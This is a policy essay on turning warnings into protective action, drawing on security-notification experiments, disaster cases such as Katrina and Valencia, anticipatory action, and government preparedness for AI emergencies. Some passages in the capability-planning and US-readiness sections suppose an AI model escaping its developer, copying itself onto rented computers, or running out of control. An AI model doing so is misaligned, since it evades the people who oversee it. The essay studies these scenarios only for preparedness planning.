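Computer scientists can experiment with warnings about insecure computers, whereas nobody can repeat a tsunami to test a different list of contacts. They scan the internet for machines with a particular flaw, randomly divide the owners into groups, and send each group a different notice or none. Then they scan again to see who has made repairs. Of the warnings whose effects have been measured, these are the closest parallel to a warning about an AI model's hacking ability.

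One of the first tests of direct warnings followed the discovery of Heartbleed in April 2014. This flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, let outsiders read private data from a server's memory. It was widely reported, but three weeks later Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found almost 589,000 machines that were still vulnerable. They set aside devices that owners probably could not patch and identified 4,648 network contacts responsible for most of the rest. They wrote to half of these contacts on 28 April and to the other half on 7 May.

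After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the group that had not yet received a notice. Both groups levelled off at about 57% within a couple of weeks of the second mailing. The notices made people act sooner, but because everyone eventually received one, the experiment could not measure how much they raised the final total. The standard was also low, since a contact counted as having begun to patch after fixing only one machine.

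All seventeen recipients who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed and done some work on it. When the researchers asked why machines were still vulnerable, the most common answers were that the recipients did not control the machines directly or that their own scans had missed them. A list of the overlooked machines could therefore help some of them, though they did not need persuading to act.

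More than 77% of the contacts in the first group never replied, but 59% of those who didn't reply had begun patching within three weeks. A missing readback is therefore poor evidence that the recipient has done nothing. The researchers could check for patching by scanning again, but a government often cannot scan inside a hospital's network.

### Direct contact and intermediaries

In early 2016 two teams tested who should be sent warnings about security problems. Frank Li and colleagues looked at three such problems: industrial control systems exposed to the internet, misconfigured firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood a victim with traffic. They sent some notices directly to network operators and others to national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which coordinate a country's response to cyber incidents. They sent a third set to US-CERT, an American federal team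 that has since become part of CISA, and asked it to pass the notices on.

Two days later, 9.8% of the operators who had received a detailed notice about their firewalls had fixed at least one machine. The figure was 3.1% when the notice went through national teams and 1.4% when it went through US-CERT. For industrial control systems, the figures were 6.8%, 1.7% and 1.0%. The US-CERT group did no better than operators who received no notice. Li's team suspected that US-CERT had not forwarded anything, and one national team told them it had received nothing. Even with the best direct notices, no more than 18% of operators fixed anything within two weeks, and no type of notice significantly increased fixes to the traffic-flooding servers.

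*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) studied 44,790 websites. Most had known flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and needed only an update. Another 925 had flaws specific to the site and probably new to its owner. The table shows the share of sites no longer vulnerable after a month.

| Recipient of the notice | WordPress flaws | Site-specific flaws |
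|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses, such as info@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Registered contact for the domain | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| Hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| CERTs and other trusted intermediaries | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Notices made much more difference when the owner could not already have known about the flaw, which is encouraging for warnings about new AI capabilities. But recipients opened only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports, so most owners never saw the details. About 40% of the recipients who did open a report fixed the flaw within a week.

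Intermediaries did best on the site-specific flaws, but one closed community of security professionals accounted for about half of the reports opened through that channel. Ten of the 20 national CERTs acknowledged the email but never opened a report, and Stock and colleagues think they probably did not pass the warnings on. Five large hosting providers, responsible for 2,082 of the sites, also opened none. Hosting companies may not have improved much since. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) finds that many still do not closely monitor abuse or make customers fix it.

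Nine of the sites had the same flaw because they all used a script from one outside supplier. The supplier fixed it on 8 February, which made all nine safe at once. By chance, all nine were in groups that were notified, so including them makes the campaign look somewhat more effective than it was. The shared fix also supports telling a program's maker first.

National teams can do much better than they did in 2016. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three campaigns about a flaw that lets outsiders alter the records directing traffic to a website. In one, the researchers wrote to 168 national teams and linked to a page where each could compare its country's progress with that of others. Together, the campaigns led to repairs on 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable servers. These totals do not separate the effect of the national teams from that of the other notices. The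 higher share for domains suggests that some servers held many domains, so a few repairs fixed many of them. About 2% of the national teams replied that the problem was outside their mandate, so the senders knew to try someone else.

These studies support contacting the operator directly and telling the intermediary as well. Relying on an intermediary without checking that it forwarded the message is risky. A direct channel works best if the recipient set it up in advance. Stock and colleagues cite earlier work by Li's team on hacked websites, in which messages through Google's console for site owners raised the likelihood of a clean-up by 50% and shortened infections by 62%. Owners who register with Google may be more careful than others, but they had also given Google a working address.

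### Details, letters and reminders

In Li's experiment, detailed emails led to about 56% more repairs than brief ones after two days. The gap later narrowed and was not statistically significant, but *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) cites several earlier studies in which fuller messages increased repairs. Brief messages also created more work for both sides. Of the 23 recipients who wrote back to Li's team for details, 15 had received a short notice without a link and only three the full version. This resembles the milling researchers have seen after short public alerts.

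Not every kind of detail helps, though. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) found that letters to website operators worked better than emails. Some messages also described how an attacker might exploit the flaw. Operators who received these descriptions fixed everything within a month in 45.3% of cases, compared with 52.0% for those who received messages without them and 4.3% for those who received nothing. One type of flaw accounted for most of the difference between the two versions, and descriptions seemed to help with other types, so this isn't evidence that descriptions put people off. But messages without them still had a very large effect. Engineers probably gain more from knowing which machine is vulnerable and how to fix it than from reading what a criminal could do.

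In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tracked notices to more than 24,000 websites to find out where the notices failed. Some of the sites had accidentally published the full history of their source code. For 1,548 of these sites, the researchers could tell when someone opened the email. People at 490 or more sites did. At 129 of those, they also opened the technical report, and 96 of the 129 sites fixed the problem. Spam filters caused some of the losses. About 10% of the sites using Google's mail service opened the message, compared with 37% of those using smaller providers. Adding a digital signature to prove who had sent the email did not help.

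The same study found that one reminder helped. After two weeks, the repair rate for the published source code was 7 percentage points higher among notified sites than among the others. The researchers then sent a reminder, and after another two weeks the difference was 11 points. A second reminder had no further effect. Li's team waited a month before writing again and saw no effect. They concluded that the remaining recipients were the wrong people, had decided not to act, or could not act. In any of these cases, it makes more sense to find another person at the organisation than to send a third email to the same address.

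### CISA's ransomware notices

CISA runs a programme of this kind for American organisations. A 2022 law requires it to look for systems with flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use and to tell the owners. CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)* explains that its regional staff phone or email the owner to give the device's make, model and internet address, and to explain how CISA found the flaw and how to fix it.

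CISA sent 1,754 of these notices in 2023. After 852 of them (49%), the owner patched the device, protected it in another way or took it offline, according to The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*. CIO Dive quotes the agency as admitting there is "room for improvement".

This looks much better than the 18% in Li's experiment, and phone calls from local staff may be part of the reason. But CISA did not keep an unnotified group for comparison, and some owners would have acted anyway, as more than a quarter of the unnotified contacts did within eight days in the Heartbleed study. CISA could not report a repair for the other half of the notices, even though they were specific, came from the government and concerned flaws that criminals were already using.

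CISA also sends more urgent notices when it has signs that intruders are already in a network and preparing to lock its files. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA sent 2,131 of these in 2024 up to November, nearly double the total for 2023. DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, puts the total since late 2022 at more than 4,300 and the damage they may have prevented at $9 billion. These figures are harder to interpret because the number of notices doesn't show how many led to repairs, and the damage estimate depends on what the intruders would have done otherwise.

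### From website owners to ministries and utilities

Most people in the experiments ran websites and had never heard of the sender. Ministries and water companies are fewer and easier to find, so an agency can call each one. Calling should avoid the largest failure in the 2016 study, in which recipients never opened 94% of the reports.

The losses after that point probably carry over, and may be worse in a large organisation, where the person who reads a notice is seldom the person who can fix the problem. The same study provides weak evidence of this. Among popular websites, fewer than 20% of the reports opened by registered contacts led to a repair, compared with 30% to 40% for the other channels, though the figure for registered contacts is based on only 30 reports. Stock and colleagues suspect that the registered owner of a large site has little contact with its engineers. A minister's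 office is even further from the engineers than a website's owner is.

Li's results for industrial control systems are the nearest evidence about utilities. Direct notices roughly tripled the share of operators who fixed something within two weeks, but most still fixed nothing. Five contacts were responsible for addresses with equipment designed for power grids, and none had repaired it after ten days. All five were internet providers, which may have had no authority over the equipment. Many operators who did act fixed only some of their machines, so a utility that an agency asks whether it has "responded" may say yes while several of its systems are still exposed.

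Owners of WordPress sites could also install a finished update in minutes, whereas a utility may have to wait for a patch and then for a safe time to shut something down. With ordinary customers, internet providers can go further and cut off a vulnerable device until its owner repairs it, a practice that Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied in *Tell Me You Fixed It*. Doing that to a hospital or power company without its agreement could cause the harm the warning was meant to prevent.

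A developer also needs more secrecy than the researchers did. The researchers could email thousands of strangers, but a developer that did this months before a release might alert attackers too. It will usually have to go through an intermediary such as CISA, which did not have access to Claude Mythos when that warning came in 2026. The results from 2016 suggest that the developer should ask the intermediary whom it has told and when. The same would apply to the coordinator that some researchers have proposed for reports on AI capabilities.

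The intermediary also needs to know whom to call. *Behind the Curtain* suggests that researchers build a shared database of contacts. For hospitals, a useful entry would list the engineer who can disconnect the records server and a colleague who can do it at night. People change jobs, so someone at the agency would have to call the numbers every few months to check them.

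## Plans, authority and money agreed in advance

A hospital engineer who takes the agency's call at night may know how to disconnect the records server but be unable to do it. The hospital may have no plan for working without the server, no rule that lets the engineer act without waiting for a manager, and no money for extra staff. New Orleans had a similar problem in August 2005. Its officials had an accurate forecast of Hurricane Katrina and had rehearsed for a storm much like it a year earlier, but nobody had hired enough bus drivers.

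### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. The House of Representatives' Select Committee on the disaster found that the official forecasts were accurate and timely and had prevented further deaths.

Planning for such a storm had begun after a near miss in 1998. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on Katrina, describes nearly five years of delay. In August 2000 Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan, and FEMA did not respond. A new FEMA director visited in 2001, was surprised to find no federal plan for New Orleans and reportedly promised to support one. The project then stopped and started because of budget problems, staff moves and disputes over its scope. When FEMA found more money in 2004, the planners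 had to spend it by the end of September. Planners usually write a plan and then test it in an exercise, but there was no time for that, so they held the exercise first and wrote the plan from its results.

In July 2004, more than 300 officials took part in an exercise based on a fictional Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, water came over the levees, 300,000 people had not evacuated, and more than 60,000 died. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House committee's report on Katrina, calls the exercise prescient. Two days before Katrina made landfall, a FEMA briefing predicted that the storm would be worse than the Pam scenario.

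The biggest gap was transport, because about 100,000 people in the area could not leave on their own. FEMA had thought the original proposal for the exercise too expensive, so the planners cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which earlier plans and studies had covered. They then had to postpone a follow-up session from September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. FEMA's director became more interested after the Indian Ocean tsunami that December, when a colleague told him that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill even more people. The session on transport took place in late July 2005. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins complained that the delay had kept the planners from producing further documents before the city needed them.

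Participants in the July session judged their transport planning "less than 10% done". They agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before landfall. This was a good trigger because it set a definite time and number. But the timeline listed the source of the buses only as "Local/State/Federal", so no one in particular was responsible for acting on it. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. According to *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate committee's list of findings, the city told state and federal officials about the shortage more than a month before the storm, and no level of government secured the drivers. A contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, the day the buses were supposed to be in place.

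Officials also disagreed about what they had promised each other. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, believed that the Pam documents committed FEMA to delivering water, food and ice two or three days after the storm. He said substantial help took 11 days. The head of the company that ran the exercise called the plan a "bridging document", which state and local officials were supposed to turn into detailed plans of their own. A FEMA official said the state had agreed to do this in six areas and had made progress in only one. The House Select Committee reports all three accounts without choosing between them. All three may have been sincere, because the plan was still a draft that the levels of government had not jointly approved.

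The Army Corps of Engineers and the local levee district also disputed which of them was responsible for the levees, and as a result neither maintained them properly. The federal government had a procedure for sending help without waiting for a state to ask, but the secretary of homeland security never activated it. Because the procedure depended on one person's decision, it was much weaker in practice than a trigger.

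State officials said the Pam exercise had greatly improved their plan for opening both sides of the motorways to outbound traffic, and more than 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before landfall. The Senate chapter concludes that the response to Katrina was better because of Pam and could have been far better if the planners had finished earlier. Pam seems to have worked best where an agency already had the means to act, as the state did with its roads, and worst where someone had to pay for drivers and sign contracts.

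### Waiting for permission in Valencia

On 29 October 2024, floods in the Valencia region of Spain killed about 230 people. The national weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest level, that morning. The regional government did not send an alert to residents' phones until 8:11 p.m., hours after people had begun to die.

Staff could have sent the alert earlier. *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*, in the Catalan newspaper Ara, reports a technician's testimony that the regional minister for emergencies, Salomé Pradas, had told staff to send nothing until she authorised it. Pradas's phone records, described in Ara's *The DANA judge*, show that she could not reach the region's president, Carlos Mazón, between 6:30 and 7:43 p.m., while officials were discussing the alert. He had spent several hours that day at lunch with a journalist. The records do not establish that she was waiting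 for his approval.

Pradas's defence is that the regional government did not have enough information to warn the public. The investigating judge rejected this argument when refusing to drop the case, and wrote of an "unbearable delay", according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*. This decision was not a verdict. The Olive Press' *Judge says former president Carlos Mazon should stand trial for total negligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the same judge said Mazón, who had resigned the previous November, should stand trial for negligence. In June a higher court refused to send him to trial because it found no evidence that he had broken the law, according to Spain in English's *Valencia court rejects trial for ex-regional leader over devastating 2024 floods* (2026). Because a delay can cost lives without being a crime, governments can rely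 only so far on the threat of prosecution to make officials act quickly.

If a rule had required staff to send the alert once a river gauge passed a certain level, they would not have needed to find either politician. The rule would have had to use the right gauge, though. The technician testified that officials first considered an alert because they were worried about the Forata dam on the Magro river, but Paiporta and Catarroja flooded from a different watercourse. A trigger based only on the dam might have sent the alert to the wrong towns.

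### Late money in Somalia

Famines develop over months, so governments have much more time to respond to them than to floods. From August 2010, famine analysts warned repeatedly that drought was likely to cause a food crisis in Somalia. Most donors increased their funding substantially only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 people died. More money would not have saved all of them, because the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and obstructed aid agencies. Agencies also feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism laws if al-Shabaab took some of their aid.

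The delay also had political causes. The think tank Chatham House studied why governments respond late to famine warnings. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on international development, Chatham House found that famine risk in the Horn of Africa and the Sahel was well understood but badly managed, and that donors and national governments often consider delay "politically rational".

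Suppose a minister in a donor country receives a warning in November of a famine the following summer. If the minister pays now and the rains come, critics will say the government wasted the money, and they will be harsher if an armed group steals the food. If the money prevents a famine, few voters will notice. If the minister waits until starving children are on television, the public will support a large donation and give the government credit for it. The people who die in the meantime cannot vote in the donor country. The government of the affected country may also have little reason to act sooner if the hungry belong to a group with no political influence.

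Prevention can be very good value without changing this calculation, because the donor pays for it and other people receive most of the return. Monnier and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar spent on preventing conflict returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict.

The Chatham House project proposed that charities praise governments that pay early and criticise those that delay. It also wanted donors to require response plans showing that agencies could deliver help in time, and it wanted agencies to store supplies near the people at risk. Public pressure might work, but charities would have to apply it again in every crisis. The other approach is for donors to decide before they know which crisis they will be paying for.

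### How anticipatory action works

In *anticipatory action*, agencies agree before a crisis what they will do when a forecast reaches a certain level, and a donor sets aside the money. Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Road to Acting Ahead*, trace the idea to the repeated failure of warnings to produce timely action. A scheme has four parts:

1. *A forecast trigger.* Planners compare past forecasts with past disasters and choose a level that justifies the action, such as a 50% chance of a severe flood. Under the rule for acting, a cheaper action justifies a lower trigger.
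2. *Money already set aside.* A fund commits a fixed sum before the flood season begins.
3. *A written plan.* It states who will do what, for whom and within how many days. Agencies collect the recipients' names and phone numbers in advance.
4. *Automatic release.* When the forecast reaches the trigger, the fund pays and the agencies start work, without holding a meeting to decide whether the forecast is convincing.

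The United Nations ran such a scheme in Bangladesh in 2020, with about $5 million from its emergency fund. A forecast ten days ahead would put the agencies on standby, and a firmer one about five days ahead would release the aid. Both forecasts came in July, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 households along the Jamuna river shortly before the flood peaked.

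Ashley Pople and colleagues surveyed households about three months later and compared recipients with similar families who had not received the money. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. They also lost fewer assets, borrowed less on costly terms, and were eating better at the time of the survey. The agency had not chosen recipients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also compared early cash with no cash, so most of its results show that money helps flooded families, not that early money helps more than late money.

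An earlier study by Clemens Gros and colleagues has the same limitation. They examined grants of about $60 that the Bangladesh Red Crescent gave to 1,039 poor households before floods in 2017. The recipients seemed to have better access to food and less distress than a comparison group.

In a newer trial in north-east Nigeria, Bedru Balana and colleagues randomly assigned households to receive cash either before the floods or afterwards. Those who received it earlier took more precautions and invested more in their livelihoods. This is stronger evidence of the value of acting early, though it comes from one region and concerns cash, which families can spend on whatever they need most. It is weaker evidence for actions that are useful only if the disaster happens.

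In their review, Jaime and colleagues conclude that acting on forecasts can improve food security and protect people's assets and livelihoods. They also find that these schemes struggle in places with poor data or armed conflict, and Somalia had both in 2011.

### When triggers fail

A trigger can fail to fire when it should. In 2015 Malawi had drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency. The policy was not anticipatory action, but it used the same kind of trigger: it was supposed to pay when a computer model of rainfall and crops showed enough damage. A drought left more than six million people in need of food, but the model did not trigger a payment. The model was set up for a slow-maturing maize, and many farmers had switched to a faster variety. The insurer corrected the mistake and paid about $8 million, but months late. An automatic system can be worse than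 leaving the decision to an official if no one checks the model against conditions on the ground.

Triggers can also fire when no disaster follows. If agencies act whenever the chance of a flood reaches 50%, up to half of their actions may not be followed by a flood, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. This matters little when the action is giving a poor family $53, which helps them even if no flood comes, but it would matter a great deal if the action were moving patients out of intensive care. Automatic release is best suited to actions that are cheap and do little harm if the forecast is wrong. For other actions, a trigger can start the preparations and leave the last step to a named person.

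Finally, the plan may not suit the disaster. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the preparations did not account for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

All three problems are likely to be worse with AI. Forecasters in Bangladesh can check a trigger against decades of river levels, but nobody has a comparable record of what happened after developers released models with a given test score. The company that measures the capability may also lose money if the trigger fires.

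### If-then commitments

AI developers have adopted triggers of their own. In 2024 the AI policy analyst Holden Karnofsky named them *if-then commitments*, promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain protections must be in place. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Twenty had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

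At least one of these triggers has worked roughly as intended. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger security and safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold. A trigger should not require proof that a threshold has been reached when the possible harm is much greater than the burden of the protection.

But a company can withdraw a commitment it has made to itself more easily than a donor can take back money already paid into a flood fund. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. The policy director of METR, which evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise so gradually that nobody would react.

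These commitments also cover only what developers will do. If a model can break into hospital records software, the company may promise to restrict access to the model, but the hospitals are no better protected against such an attack. Governments have mostly not made matching promises. Mengesha and colleagues point out that current AI rules assume a government can check a developer's report, compel the company to act and contain the damage, but do not specify how. The EU's code of practice comes close to using developers' forecasts for planning. It asks companies to describe at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might reach it. These estimates would give officials time to prepare, but the code does not require them to.

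A government could make its own commitment to act within two days if federal testers confirm that an unreleased model can break into software used by more than 100 hospitals. CISA would phone each hospital's emergency contact, the health department would release overtime money from an existing fund, and regulators would suspend penalties for keeping records on paper. Each of these steps needs legal authority and a budget, so a legislature would have to act well before any particular model existed.

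### Planning for capabilities instead of scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should rely less on predicting AI disasters. Officials usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top of the list. This works poorly for AI because experts' forecasts differ widely. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or judged less likely than once in 100,000 years, which may exclude some of the most serious ones.

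They think it is easier to say what a government would need to be able to do. If a model escaped from its developer and copied itself onto rented computers, someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. These needs are the same whether the chance of an escape is 10% or 0.1%.

Their method starts with 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, rather than the most likely ones. They then listed 65 government capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether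 anything else could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects. Officials can then choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

In a pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and it treats the results as an illustration. It judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government that had 11 of them might still fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model in use met it in 32%. Coordination looks like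 a sensible thing to fund first, but governments also need other capabilities to coordinate.

The paper's cheapest recommendation is to choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis now and check that it has working contacts with developers, suppliers and allied governments. It notes that governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and that it would have been better to have them beforehand.

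This approach conflicts with if-then commitments less than it seems to. Mengesha and colleagues criticise thresholds because people can argue about where they should lie, or whether a model has crossed one, and do nothing in the meantime. They add that developers' published thresholds differ and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model crosses them. But they say that if-then commitments partly avoid the need for prediction, and they acknowledge that their own method, which identifies what a government should be able to do, does not specify the triggers that determine when it should start.

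Specific plans and general capabilities compete for money. A health ministry could spend its budget on a detailed plan for an attack on one brand of records software, or on training hospitals to work from paper whenever electronic records are unavailable. The training would still be useful if the attack hit a different program or a fire destroyed the server, so it makes sense to pay for general capabilities first and then set triggers for using them. Some protection will always have to be specific, though, because training can't fix a flaw in the software.

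Katrina supports part of this argument. The Pam scenario was close to what happened, so a better prediction would have added little. The city lacked a capability, but the planners had identified that too, down to the number of drivers. Listing capabilities is no more useful than describing scenarios if nobody funds them. The exercise also shows why planners still need detailed scenarios, since they might otherwise have assumed that New Orleans could evacuate without checking who would drive the buses.

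The choice of scenarios can also distort the list. In the 2000s the US government derived its list of necessary capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by stating in advance how their scenarios must differ, but another team could choose other differences and so arrive at different priorities.

### Gaps in American emergency plans for AI

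The most detailed study of the US government's readiness for an AI emergency is *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, July 2024). It considers three hypothetical emergencies: a company losing control of a model that speeds up AI research, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users removing the safeguards from a downloadable model to make biological weapons. For each one, it examines whether the government would detect the danger, inform senior officials and respond in time.

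They found gaps at all three stages. Employees of AI companies would probably notice the danger first, but might not know whom to tell. A junior official who received their report might not know where to send it. A senior official might dismiss it because they didn't understand why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Even if the warning got through, agencies would have no specific plan to follow. The government's National Preparedness Report did not list AI as a risk.

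Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with developers' employees and an office responsible for AI emergencies. They also wanted written plans with red lines that would activate them, simple flowcharts, and contact details for officials, AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power. Regular drills would show whether the plans worked. After Hurricane Pam, it also seems necessary to give someone a budget and a deadline for fixing the problems that drills reveal.

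The study is based on public information and the researchers' own scenarios, not on a test of any agency. Parts of it are out of date because it relied on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The warning system that the Super Intelligence Force plans to build could fix some problems with passing reports upwards, but it would not by itself give agencies a plan for what to do next. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found that work on AI emergencies still mostly covered single threats or a few hand-picked scenarios, and that nobody had systematically worked out which capabilities governments would need across a wide range of scenarios.

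### China's four phases

China is extending the emergency system it uses for natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics to cover AI security incidents. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for danger and issuing warnings, rescuing people and containing the damage, and rebuilding. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that require widespread monitoring and prevention.

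Zhang and colleagues describe how a national standards committee, TC260, then applied the four phases to generative AI in non-binding guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, companies that provide AI services should prepare for emergencies, monitor their systems continuously, act quickly when incidents occur and review their response afterwards. Defining severity levels in advance is useful because a company and a regulator can then argue less during an incident about how serious it is.

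China requires companies to register many public-facing AI models and pass a security assessment before release, whereas the American framework is voluntary. But the 31 risks in the Chinese assessment mostly concern content, discrimination, individual rights and reliability, rather than whether a model could help someone attack a hospital. Zhang and colleagues propose adding tests for catastrophic risks and making registration depend on an if-then policy. Regulators considered something similar in a 2024 draft of the technical standard, which mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons.

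Chinese authorities have also shown that they can act quickly. After OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone can download, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators moved to restrict it in state-owned firms and government agencies. The national cyber emergency centre warned that it could misunderstand instructions and delete important data. That danger was much smaller than the ones Zhang and colleagues have in mind, and the government already controlled the organisations it was restricting.

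Their own proposals focus on the first two phases. They compare these measures to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. TC260's guidelines do cover response and recovery, but they are written for AI companies, so a Chinese hospital would need a separate plan for running its wards without the records server.

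## How much time a notice must give

Even a hospital with a plan, a budget and permission to act needs time to carry out the plan. Thirty days' notice of a dangerous model may sound like enough, but officials use up part of it before anyone starts protective work. The *useful lead time* is what remains:

useful lead time = notice given − (delivery + checking + decision)

### Where 30 days go

Suppose the developer tells the government on 12 April that its model can break into the hospital records software, and that it will release the model on 12 May. The notice takes three days to reach testers with the right security clearance. They spend ten days reproducing the finding, and officials take another four to decide what to do. The agency then needs three days to reach the software's maker and the hospitals. That leaves ten days for repairs. If the maker takes a week to write and test a patch,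 the hospitals have three days to install it.

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why short notices help so little. The overhead takes 20 days however long the notice is, so 30 days' notice would leave 10 days for repairs, while 90 days' notice would leave 70. With 14 days' notice, the model would come out the day after the testers finished, leaving no time for repairs.

Officials and developers can also save time without delaying the release. If the developer tells the maker on 12 April, the maker can write the patch while the testers check the finding, and the hospitals get all ten days to install it. Checking is harder to shorten because testers who rush are more likely to pass on a false alarm.

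### How long protection takes

Blocking a server's internet connections may take a day or two, but patching is much slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches covered flaws in devices that connect a company's network to the internet, such as firewalls. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year, and the median repair took 32 days. If no patch exists, the software maker must write one first. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days for that and gives users another 30 days to install the patch before publishing the details.

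Industrial operators may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Engineers at American nuclear plants leave some work for refuelling stops, which happen only every 18 to 24 months. Training also takes longer than it seems, because staff work in shifts. A hospital that can take 60 people a day off the wards to practise with paper records needs 34 days to train 2,000.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but updating the screening software takes months. In a project begun in 2023, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software missed them. They kept the method secret while suppliers repaired the software, then published their findings in October 2025. The repaired software caught, on average, 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. Changing the rules can take even longer. In May 2025 President Trump gave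 officials 90 days to revise the federal framework for DNA screening, and they missed the deadline.

Medical stocks take even longer to build. Regulators authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments and drug companies have since adopted a target of 100 days, which does not include making enough doses for everyone.

| Protective step | Time for the step | Notice needed, with 20 days of overhead |
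|---|---|---|
| Block the server's internet connections | 1 to 2 days | About 3 weeks |
| Install an existing patch on an internet-facing device | 32 days (median) | 52 days |
| Train 2,000 hospital staff to work from paper | 34 days | 54 days |
| Write and install a new patch | Up to 120 days on Project Zero's timetable | Up to 140 days |
| Update DNA screening software | Months | Months |
| Develop a new vaccine | 100 days (target) to 326 days | 120 to 346 days, plus manufacturing |
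| Repair equipment during a planned shutdown | Up to 24 months | Up to about 2 years |

Only the least demanding step fits within 30 days. The median of 52 days to apply an existing patch is an optimistic estimate, since half of the repairs took longer and many were never made.

Cyber and biological warnings therefore need different notice periods. Criminals can use a model's hacking ability on the day they get access to it. They also move quickly once they know of a flaw. About a third of the flaws that the security firm VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they became public. But defenders can use the same model to find flaws, and they can often fix them completely. Two or three months' notice, with early access to the model for software makers, could protect many ordinary systems.

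Someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory, which may give defenders extra weeks or months after a model's release. However, the main protections take most of a year or more. A government that waits for test results on a finished model will usually start on a vaccine too late, so biological warnings have to begin as forecasts.

### How 90 days became 30

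The American government's 30-day limit was a political compromise. The draft order that Trump refused to sign on 21 May 2026 allowed up to 90 days (full text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*). Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to a client briefing by the lobbying firm BGR.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the draft's voluntary system, while the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against it. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross then revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting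 more powerful. Trump gave his approval on 1 June, when he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

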